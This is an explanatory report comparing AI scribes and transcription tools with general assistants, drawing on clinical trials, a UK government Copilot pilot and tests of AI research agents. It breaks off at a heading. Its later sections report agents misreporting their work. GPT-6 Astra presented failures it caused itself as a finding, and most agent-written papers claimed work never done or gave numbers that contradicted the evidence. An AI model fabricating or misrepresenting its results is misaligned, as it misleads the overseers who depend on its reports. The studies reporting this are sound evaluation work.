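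The typical UW Health practitioner used the scribe for 71 percent of notes, and this heavier use probably explains part of the difference between the trials. The UW Health trial admitted only people who were willing to use the technology and saw at least 20 patients a week, so its results may not apply to reluctant or part-time staff.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a July 2026 review, cites a third randomised trial with results in the same direction. This crossover trial of two scribes found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

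### Burnout and errors

Physicians who used either scribe in the UCLA trial scored better on measures of stress. On a 40-point scale of burnout and working conditions, they improved more than the control group, by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the interval for Nabla just included zero.

DAX therefore did at least as well as Nabla on these measures while saving almost no time. Not having to remember a conversation until the evening may be a relief even if the note takes just as long. The physicians also knew whether they had been given a scribe, so part of the improvement may reflect their expectations, a weakness the time logs don't have.

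Between the start and end of the trial at UW Health, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 percent, and the share with high professional fulfilment rose from 25.8 to 41.5 percent. These are simple before-and-after comparisons. According to the medical news site Consultant360, the full analysis found that exhaustion and detachment from other people fell, but fulfilment did not rise significantly.

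Physicians in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (2.7 or 2.8 on a five-point scale, depending on the scribe). The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event, and the physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither the ratings nor the safety count would include errors that nobody noticed. Hospitals using Whisper had to watch for invented sentences, but notes carry a different risk because a language model can leave out an important fact even when the transcript is perfect.

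UW Health checked more notes but less directly, using a language model to judge them as part of its plan for monitoring quality. A sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently out of 5. The lowest average, 3.97, was for combining information from different sources. It is hard to estimate the risk to patients from these averages, since one wrong dose among hundreds of good notes would barely change them.

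### Results outside the trials

Larger studies without random assignment have found savings closer to UW Health's. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a study that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour day. Use was uneven here too. Of the 1,357 adopters whose level of use was known, only 577 (43 percent) used the scribe for at least half their notes.

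Some studies have no comparison group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the burnout rate among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* warns that clinicians who choose to use a scribe may differ from those who don't. Results can also improve over time without a scribe. UCLA's Nabla users saved 41 seconds, but the control group saved 18, so a study of the Nabla users alone would have overstated the scribe's effect.

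Simulations can exaggerate the benefit in a different way. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers saw simulated patients with and without an AI scribe. The scribe cut the share of the visit spent on documentation from 36.3 percent to 11.2 percent, a reduction of 69 percent, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

Clinicians have usually found other ways to write notes faster. Before the UW Health trial, 56 of the 66 participants used templates, and 39 used Fluency Direct, a dictation product. The group still saved about 20 minutes a day. Because most participants already had speech recognition, this trial comes closest to separating the effect of transcription from that of note-writing. Some of the saving probably came from the language model that writes the note, and some from no longer having to dictate after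 the patient had left. A direct test would give some doctors a scribe and others only dictation.

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which AI scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation but made the notes longer. The next doctor to see the patient has more to read, and studies that time only the writer don't measure this extra reading time.

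The pooled evidence leaves it unclear how much time scribes save. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, estimates the effect on documentation time at −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes a large saving, no saving and a moderate increase. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as low. The two trials at UCLA and UW Health are a better guide, and they suggest that a scribe saves a typical doctor between a few minutes and 20 minutes a day.

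### What happened when UW Health expanded its scribe

By January 2026, UW Health had extended its scribe from the 66 trial participants to 556 practitioners, and aimed to reach 800. Afshar and Baumann report that the scribe had drafted 208,447 notes and that practitioners used it for 64.2 percent of the notes it was suitable for.

The reported financial saving came from replacing virtual scribes, people UW Health had been paying to write practitioners' notes from another location. The number of practitioners with a virtual scribe fell from 250 to 35, and spending on the service fell by $4.4 million, or roughly $20,000 for each practitioner who stopped using it.

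This is the reduction in spending on human scribes, before subtracting the cost of the software. The saving also depends on UW Health's earlier use of scribes. A clinic whose doctors type their own notes has no scribes to replace, and would have to justify the software by the time it saves or its effect on burnout.

### How organisations choose a tool

UCLA ran its trial to compare the two scribes before introducing one across its health system, according to the registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah. Few buyers can run a randomised trial with 238 doctors, but most can try several tools on their own recordings or pages.

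Stephanie Walter, an analyst at HyperFRAME Research, told Kerner that companies should test document readers on their hardest documents and measure whether the step that uses the output works. The accountant from the OCR example could run a small test with 50 of the worst scans and check whether the right totals reach the accounting software. A newsroom could do the same with interviews recorded in cafés and over bad phone lines, and time how long an editor takes to correct each transcript.

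A test result can go out of date because suppliers change hosted products without telling customers. Afshar and Baumann point out that a scribe in week 15 may not work the same way as it did in week 2. UW Health therefore checks its usage and documentation figures every two weeks for sudden changes, and investigates any it finds. Consultant360 reports that UW Health found no such changes during the trial.

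Price matters most to customers with large archives, but checking the output can cost more than buyers expect. In the BARC survey, 43 percent of the organisations that answered a question about costs said that validation and quality control had cost more than planned. The question covered all their AI projects, not only those for reading documents.

Language support can rule out a tool, just as delay can for live captions. Cohere promises stable accuracy for its Parse 5 document reader in nine languages, with lower accuracy in others. Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built itself, can transcribe English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese, including conversations that mix them. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scribe with public code that hospitals could build on to make their own.

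Privacy often determines where the software runs. A small recogniser can run on a journalist's laptop, but an organisation with millions of pages may need more computing power than it owns. As a compromise, some suppliers will run the software on a separate system for a single customer, as Cohere does with Parse 5. The people in a recording may also have to consent. At UW Health, 99.92 percent of patients did, and only 22 declined.

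The tool also has to work with the software and devices people already use. To join the UW Health trial, practitioners needed access to the phone app of Epic, their medical record system, and an Apple device, the only kind the scribe worked on. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) lists integration with record systems among the main obstacles to wider use of scribes, along with billing codes and the difficulty of evaluating them in practice.

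Kerner observes that the document services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Databricks compete more on how well they fit with a customer's other systems than on accuracy. The ones included in Cohere's comparison had the lowest scores. A company that already keeps its files with one of these suppliers may still be right to use its document service if moving the files would cost more than correcting the extra errors.

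Buyers' measures of success reflect these priorities. When Adrian and Rogers asked how organisations judged their AI projects, 36 percent chose customer satisfaction, 30 percent cost, and 24 percent the accuracy and trustworthiness of the results. Accuracy and trustworthiness had ranked first in the previous survey, at 33 percent, when most respondents were still planning their projects.

### Why adoption is weak evidence of benefit

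An organisation may adopt a tool because it comes with another product. In the BARC survey, 35 percent of organisations said that their existing technology suppliers played a leading role in their AI projects, compared with 24 percent for new suppliers. When a video-call service adds captions or an office package adds a document reader, the number of people with access can rise suddenly, even if nobody has decided that the feature is useful.

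Employers also choose tools for their staff. Every physician in UCLA's two scribe groups had a scribe, so counting licences would put adoption at 100 percent, but they used it in only about three visits in ten. Journalists seem to have more freedom. While 49 percent used AI for transcription at least monthly, only 34 percent said their main news outlet used it for this, apart from their own use. Many of them probably found a tool themselves, which is better evidence that they consider it worth having than if an employer had supplied it.

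Frequent use doesn't prove that a tool has reduced someone's workload. In a Reuters Institute survey, journalists who used AI more often were more likely to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Checking AI output may have added to those tasks, or people with a lot of tedious work may have turned to AI for help. A survey at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right, and this result covers all uses of AI, not just transcription.

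People can also use one kind of AI tool while thinking they are using another. Someone who dictates to Gemini's Mac app would probably report using a chat assistant, not the dedicated model behind the dictation. A doctor who uses an AI scribe might report using transcription software, although a general model writes the note. A survey of which kind of AI people find useful would misclassify both answers.

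## Why general assistants are often judged less useful, and whether they are

When ChatGPT was still new, an academic wrote on a web forum that they had mostly given up on it because it found only the best-known references, made things up about their field, and wrote in a style that would have embarrassed them in an email to a student. Then they noticed that the phone app had a dictation feature, which ran on Whisper, and used it to dictate an 898-word post in eight and a half minutes. At their usual writing speed of 14 to 20 words a minute, the post would have taken about an hour.

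The academic found speech recognition far more useful than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT added the punctuation, paragraphs and headings to the dictated text. It altered what they had said unless they told it not to change the content. If they dictated for more than about ten minutes, it sometimes changed the content despite that instruction, or cut the text short.

### What the critics object to

Some well-known critics of the AI industry hold similar views. Molly White's *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* compares AI tools to a "sometimes sloppy intern". White, who made her name criticising blockchains, found chat models useful for proofreading and short pieces of code. She also counts another user's speech-recognition subtitles among the uses that are hard to dismiss. Her examples date from spring 2024.

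White's main practical complaint is errors. When she asked Claude to proofread a newsletter, it listed eight problems, but three weren't real. For example, it mistook correct 2024 dates for typos. A coding assistant suggested plausible code that didn't work, and she eventually turned it off. She concludes that people have to check everything a chat model produces carefully, and she wouldn't trust one with anything important.

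Speech recognisers make mistakes too, and Whisper has produced whole sentences that nobody said. But a transcript can be much quicker to check than a chat model's answer, because the user can play the recording, whereas checking an unfamiliar fact from a chat model often means researching it again. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow describes looking for a quotation he had heard on a podcast. He ran Whisper on his laptop over the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, searched the transcripts, and played the recording at that point to make sure. He also corrected a few small errors, according to his original magazine column, which Six Colors' *Reverse Centaurs* (2025) quotes.

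Some critics also dislike the style of chat models. White compares their tone to the sugary voice that she and other waitresses used with customers, and found that asking for a different tone didn't help much. Dictation mostly avoids this problem because the words are the user's own. A more capable chat model may not satisfy these critics, since they want to sound like themselves.

White also questions whether some of the tasks are worth doing, and suggests that if people only want the summary of a meeting, the meeting could have been an email. Few people would question whether an interview is worth transcribing. Nieman Lab quotes a journalist whose hands and back used to cramp from typing up recordings, and who often interviewed people by phone just to avoid it. Manton Reece, who added Whisper transcripts to the blogging service Micro.blog, called them one of AI's "more practical, time-saving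 solutions", according to One Man and His Blog's *Micro.blog’s podcast transcripts and assistive AI* (2023). Reece was selling the feature, but podcasters had an obvious use for it.

White's ethical objections include the electricity and water that chat models use, the badly paid workers who label their training data, and the use of other people's work without consent. Some of these also apply to speech recognition, since OpenAI trained Whisper on audio it found online. Sumana Harihareswara, whose subtitles White mentions, recommends Whisper and reflects on the ethics of using it in *Speech-to-text with Whisper* (2022). Doctorow calls the climate impact of creating such models terrible, but says that running Whisper didn't even switch on his laptop's fan. That advantage comes more from a model's small size than from its being dedicated to one task, since small general models also run on laptops.

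Doctorow thinks the main issue is who decides how a tool is used. He calls a person who gets help from a machine a "centaur", and a person who has to assist a machine a "reverse centaur". He was a centaur when he searched his podcasts. His example of a reverse centaur is a freelancer who was almost the only author of a 64-page newspaper supplement, which included a summer reading list with books that didn't exist. He argues that nobody could have done that much work properly. The distinction applies to any kind of model. A typist would also be a reverse centaur if her employer replaced her normal work with correcting machine transcripts at a pace that left no time to listen.

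The last complaint is about hype. White argues that a "kind of useful" technology cannot support a hundred-billion-dollar industry. Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), says the industry promises investors that an employer will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the AI company the other half. He has since published a book on the subject, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Longreads, 2026). On his site Pluralistic, he also argues that low-stakes uses of AI are low-value because people would pay only a little for them.

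Transcription fits that description, at ten cents for an hour-long interview. But the price is low partly because many companies compete and some recognisers are free, and the journalist still saves hours of typing. Whether AI products help their users is a separate question from whether the companies can justify their investors' money. People easily confuse the two because chat assistants come with much larger promises. Someone who has heard that an assistant will replace them may see it as a failure if it saves them an hour, even though they would be satisfied with a recogniser that did the same.

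### What an office trial found

None of these complaints measures how much time an assistant saves. The UK Department for Business and Trade tried to measure this in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In late 2024 it gave 1,000 staff three-month licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chat assistant to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. About 70 percent of these staff were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random.

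In November, the evaluators asked participants to keep a diary for a week, noting each use of Copilot, how long the task took, and how long it would have taken without it. They analysed 300 diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses. The most common was transcribing or summarising a meeting.

| Task | Recorded uses | Hours saved per use, as reported | Hours saved per use, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
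| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making or editing a presentation | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjusted figures count time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. This rule is a sensible guard against busywork, but it can be too strict. The saving for meetings fell mainly because staff transcribed or summarised some meetings that they would otherwise have left unrecorded, and those records may still be worth having. Doctorow would never have typed out 30 hours of podcasts, so the same rule could count the time he spent on his successful search as a loss.

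The adjusted savings, multiplied by the number of uses and added up across all the tasks in the evaluation, total roughly 600 hours, or two hours per person that week. Drafting accounts for about 150 of those hours. Meetings account for about 160, so about a quarter of the time that a general assistant saved came from a task that starts with speech recognition.

These are the users' own estimates. To check them, the evaluators watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users took under 13 minutes to summarise and compare two reports, while the others took almost 42, and the Copilot users' summaries were more accurate. In the spreadsheet task, however, Copilot users were slower (25 minutes compared with 20) and less accurate (1.5 out of 5 compared with 2.7). They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5.

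Each group had only two or three people, so one very quick or careless person could have produced any of these gaps. The spreadsheet result still gives reason to doubt the diaries, in which people claimed to save time on data analysis. The evaluators couldn't check the saving on meetings because the task didn't suit a short session.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, but measuring productivity wasn't a main aim and they collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, though the evaluators interviewed only six of them. Some participants spent the time they saved on more important work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, which benefits the person who takes it but wouldn't appear in a measure of output.

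Participants liked Copilot more than these results might suggest. In the diaries, 72 percent said they were satisfied, fewer than 1 percent said they were dissatisfied, and 19 percent didn't answer. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend it. A participant with a hearing disability said they could now take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. Staff in legal and policy roles found it less suitable, and one explained that with legal text "it's important that every word is right".

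The pilot was part of a larger experiment in which the UK Government gave licences to 20,000 employees. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that participants estimated saving an average of 26 minutes a day, close to the 24 minutes a day implied by two hours a week. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both figures are self-reported.

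The Department for Work and Pensions ran its own evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, covering time, job satisfaction and quality of work. Users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users for job satisfaction on a seven-point scale and rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The department didn't assign licences at random or survey staff before the trial, so the users may have been happier to begin with.

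People can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's later results, from newer tools, suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The original trial is now a poor guide to what coding assistants can do, but it is still a good reason to measure how long tasks take rather than rely on people's own estimates.

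### Current models on real work

Copilot in 2024 was much less capable than the assistants of late 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. In the Copilot pilot, scheduling was one of the tasks on which staff lost time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Astra still falls short on more than a quarter of the test, and many people could do a small job in less than 40 minutes. But the user can do something else while the model works, as Doctorow did while Whisper transcribed his podcasts.

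Programmers give the new models some of their strongest praise. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens on every practical task its writers could think of, and concluded that the model was one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This is the opinion of enthusiasts and not the result of a trial, but it is based on far more use than most people's complaints about chatbots.

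General assistants do worse in tests that hold finished work to a professional standard. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of the 240 projects in July 2026, or about 39. The best result when the benchmark launched was 2.5 percent, or six projects. The projects were worth an average of $600 each, so they are much larger jobs than drafting an email.

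The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Early in 2026, its researcher Anson Ho argued that people should regularly try AI on tasks from their jobs, because standard benchmarks all had similar problems. The AI agents he tried failed every task. In October, a larger test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

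In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) listed the requirements a human employee would have to meet for each task. They report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of them on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered one, while a human designer's was clean and simple.

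A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two top scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

However, Epoch's tests may understate progress. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the average score will rise more slowly than the models' usefulness. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that failed work can still be helpful, although a person has to find and fix the mistakes. They suggest this need for correction may explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

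Much of the recent improvement in general assistants is in work that many people never do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 a major advance for long or difficult tasks but no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones. Someone who mainly asks for recipes and help with emails could reasonably see no improvement.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* and argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Their benchmark therefore concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government work, so it offers little evidence about staff like those in the Copilot pilot. The price matters less for small jobs. At the $8 per million input tokens that Mowshowitz gives, Fable 5.2 could read the transcript of an hour-long interview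 for about ten cents, which is what Microsoft charges to make the transcript.

### One task against every task

People judge a transcription tool on how well it transcribes, but they judge an assistant on whatever they happened to try. The Copilot diaries allow a fairer comparison because the same people recorded both kinds of use. Drafting a report with Copilot saved almost twice as much time per use as transcribing or summarising a meeting, while using it for scheduling lost time. An official who writes briefings all week would probably have found Copilot's general abilities more useful than its help with meetings. The opposite may well be true for the journalist, who spends hours typing up interviews.

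The average over all tasks was about 26 minutes saved per use, compared with 42 for meetings. Tasks such as scheduling lower an assistant's average but not a speech recogniser's, because nobody uses a recogniser for them. It is unfair to blame an assistant for the tasks it does badly if users can avoid them, but users first have to spend time finding out which tasks those are, which they don't have to do with a dictation button. White dismissed chat models after her first poor results, and found uses for them only after more experimenting. Copilot users who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied than the rest, though people who already liked the tool may have spent longer learning it.

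Specialised tools and general assistants are also often held to different standards. A 9,000-word transcript with 180 errors isn't ready to publish, but the journalist who corrects it still saves hours. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI draft that needed the same amount of correction could count as a failure. That is the right way to test whether AI can replace a freelancer, but it doesn't measure how much time the draft would save the freelancer. Many speech recognisers would also fail on a noisy meeting if they had to do a transcriber's whole job unaided.

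Old impressions probably hurt the reputation of assistants more than that of transcribers. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT because it invented references may not have tried it again, and would have missed the rise from six successful freelance projects to 39, whereas a dictation user sees each improvement without doing anything new. Familiarity can also make a transcriber seem better than it is, because invented text often reads well and few people replay the whole recording. In the Copilot pilot, 22 percent of participants reported noticing false or misleading information. Users of a transcription tool might report fewer errors simply because they had less chance of spotting them.

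Small savings are also hard to notice. Participants in the pilot each recorded fewer than five uses during the diary week and estimated that the assistant saved them an average of 12 minutes per email. When the evaluators timed people writing emails, the difference was only 13 seconds. A journalist who no longer has to type out a long interview saves most of an afternoon at once, and she will remember that even if small savings elsewhere add up to more over a month.

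Doctorow's point about control is harder to test. The Copilot pilot offers only weak evidence that choice matters less than he thinks. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between volunteers and staff whom the department chose at random, but only about 54 of the 300 diaries came from the randomly chosen staff. Licence holders also didn't have to use Copilot, and in a typical week about a third of them didn't. A proper test would study workers whose employers had cut jobs and expected AI to make up the difference.

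Reviewers, like survey respondents, may also credit the wrong part of a product. Tom's Guide's *I tried ChatGPT’s Voice-to-Text feature* rates ChatGPT above the transcription apps Otter and Google Recorder. The reviewer credits the assistant with both its accuracy in a noisy kitchen and its summaries. The academic on the forum used a similar feature and considered it the only good part of an assistant they had otherwise abandoned. Neither measured error rates, so their opposite conclusions reflect how they classified the feature more than how well it worked.

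## Why a narrow task is easier to rely on, and how to measure what a tool is worth

Suppose the journalist runs her interview through a speech recogniser while her editor asks a chat model for a strategy memo on whether the newspaper should start a podcast. Both get several pages of fluent text within a few minutes, but the journalist can use hers much sooner, mostly because of the task she set.

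### What makes transcription dependable

A transcript has a fixed form. It contains the words of the recording in order, perhaps with times and speaker labels, so she and anyone writing a program to process it know what to expect. Document OCR output has a looser form, because there is often more than one reasonable way to lay out a table. In Reducto's tests, one table scored zero because of its layout, even though every number was right. The memo has hardly any fixed form. It could run to one page or ten, and two good memos might not share a sentence.

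The correct transcript is also mostly fixed before the software runs, because the guest has already spoken. Even careful human transcripts differ, though, because transcribers have to decide how to handle hesitations and false starts. A printed page leaves less to decide, since even the commas are already there, but someone still has to choose whether a sidebar goes before or after the main text. In contrast, whether the newspaper should start a podcast depends on what listeners and rivals do next year.

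Even experts often disagree about finished work of that kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran in 2014 and again in 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

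Most transcription errors affect only a word or two. A recogniser that writes "third counties" for "third countries" can still get the rest of the speech right. Whisper is a partial exception, because an error in one 30-second window can cause errors in the next. Errors can spread further on a page, where a document reader that skips one table cell may put every later figure in that row under the wrong heading. In a memo, an error affects the conclusions that depend on it. A model that overestimates the size of the audience will also get the budget and the recommendation wrong, even if the reasoning that connects them is sound.

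Kirgis and colleagues saw an error of this kind affect whole research projects. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents later ran hundreds of experiments, but neither fundamentally changed its approach again.

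The journalist can settle most doubtful words by playing the recording, and the accountant can check a number against the scan in a few seconds. Being able to check output against its source depends on how the tool is set up as well as on the task. Nabla erased its audio, so clinicians using it could check a note only against their memory. The editor can look up each fact in the memo but has no document to check the recommendation against.

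A good record of the work can make part of an open-ended task checkable. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents each write 15 scientific papers on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A reader with only the papers could easily have missed these problems.

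Developers can also train a speech recogniser on transcripts like those a careful person would write, which is almost exactly what its users want. Small differences between the training transcripts and what users want still cause errors. Whisper learned to output phrases such as "thanks for watching" from online subtitles, and several models reproduce the mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. Document readers learn from the text of pages in much the same way, but what they learn about language can lead them to correct a misspelling that the user wanted to keep.

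The memo is meant to help the newspaper make a good decision, but nobody will know whether it did for a year or more. Developers therefore have to train on a substitute, such as whether a reader or another model likes the memo, and a persuasive but unsound memo can score as well as a sound one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

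### Is narrowness the cause?

These properties belong to the task, so they also hold when a general model does it. The journalist can check a transcript from Gemini 3.1 Pro against the recording just as easily as one from MAI-Transcribe-2, and she will probably find only slightly more errors.

General models also do some of their most impressive work where answers can be checked. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. This check needs no judgement, even though finding the proof may take years. Experts can also check a proof line by line without a formal version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture, open since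 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones.

Narrow tools can fail without anyone noticing. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict which hospital patients would get sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool did only one job and its output had a fixed form, but staff could not check its predictions right away, as they could check a transcript against a recording. Nobody yet knew who would get sepsis, so a patient the tool had missed looked like any other unflagged patient until the illness showed.

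Checkable answers don't guarantee success either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for work its staff delegated to AI agents. The agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Programmers can test code, so the high failure rate probably has more to do with the difficulty of the tasks than with difficulty recognising a good answer.

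An experiment at Epoch AI more clearly separates the difficulty of measuring whether an idea works from the difficulty of thinking of a better one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of that technique's improvement.

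Agents sometimes miss requirements that are trivial to check. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents had instructions about length and could count the pages.

One advantage of a narrow product is that its request is fixed, so it is less likely to respond to the speech in a recording instead of transcribing it. Someone who uses the same tool for the same job every day also learns where it goes wrong. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues for a stronger focus on AI systems that people don't use through conversation. A company could follow that advice with a general model by putting it behind a button marked "Transcribe".

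### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

If the task matters more than the type of model, the editor needs to know whether general models are also becoming good at work like the memo. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that progress on tasks that are easy to check is a poor guide to this. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use such tasks, and AI has improved rapidly on them, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones.

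Their main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which all three took part. The agents did all the engineering without help, repairing rented computers that kept crashing, running the experiments and producing complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One grader complained that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

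The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that models can already recognise good research and only need to learn to produce it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

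The experiment covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the result.

Other tests from autumn 2026 also found weak judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR, which ran the trial of programmers, added a task to its evaluations that asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In another added task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder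 to measure.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better research questions.

The best reply comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, before the essay. Anthropic reports that every ability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve. In May, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding sessions at the company, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model from November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher in 51 percent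 of cases, and the best model from April 2026 did so in 64 percent.

A Claude model judged the results in both tests, so the absolute figures may be too generous. Anthropic also acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments when the human's decision could have been better, so 64 percent doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than a researcher. But a lenient judge would inflate both early and late scores, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point rise. Hall and Myers mention newer analyses that also support this progress, in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

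Part of the disagreement is about what "open-ended" means. Anthropic's example is a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little guidance, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible. Claude had to work out the method, but anyone could check whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Kirgis and colleagues asked their agents to decide what evidence would answer a question and when the answer was good enough to publish. Models could improve quickly at the first kind of work and slowly at the second. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain when Claude has to use judgement to choose goals.

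The evidence for a gap in late 2026 is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it is growing is weak. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single period, and they would need to repeat the test with later models to show growth, which they plan to do. Anthropic's measurements over time suggest the opposite trend, although its tasks were easier to check.

Anthropic's second reply is that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The same could be true of office work. The editor's memo depends on audience figures, production costs and rivals' advertising rates, all of which someone can check. A chat model could gather these figures, and the editor could make the recommendation.

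### Calculating net benefit

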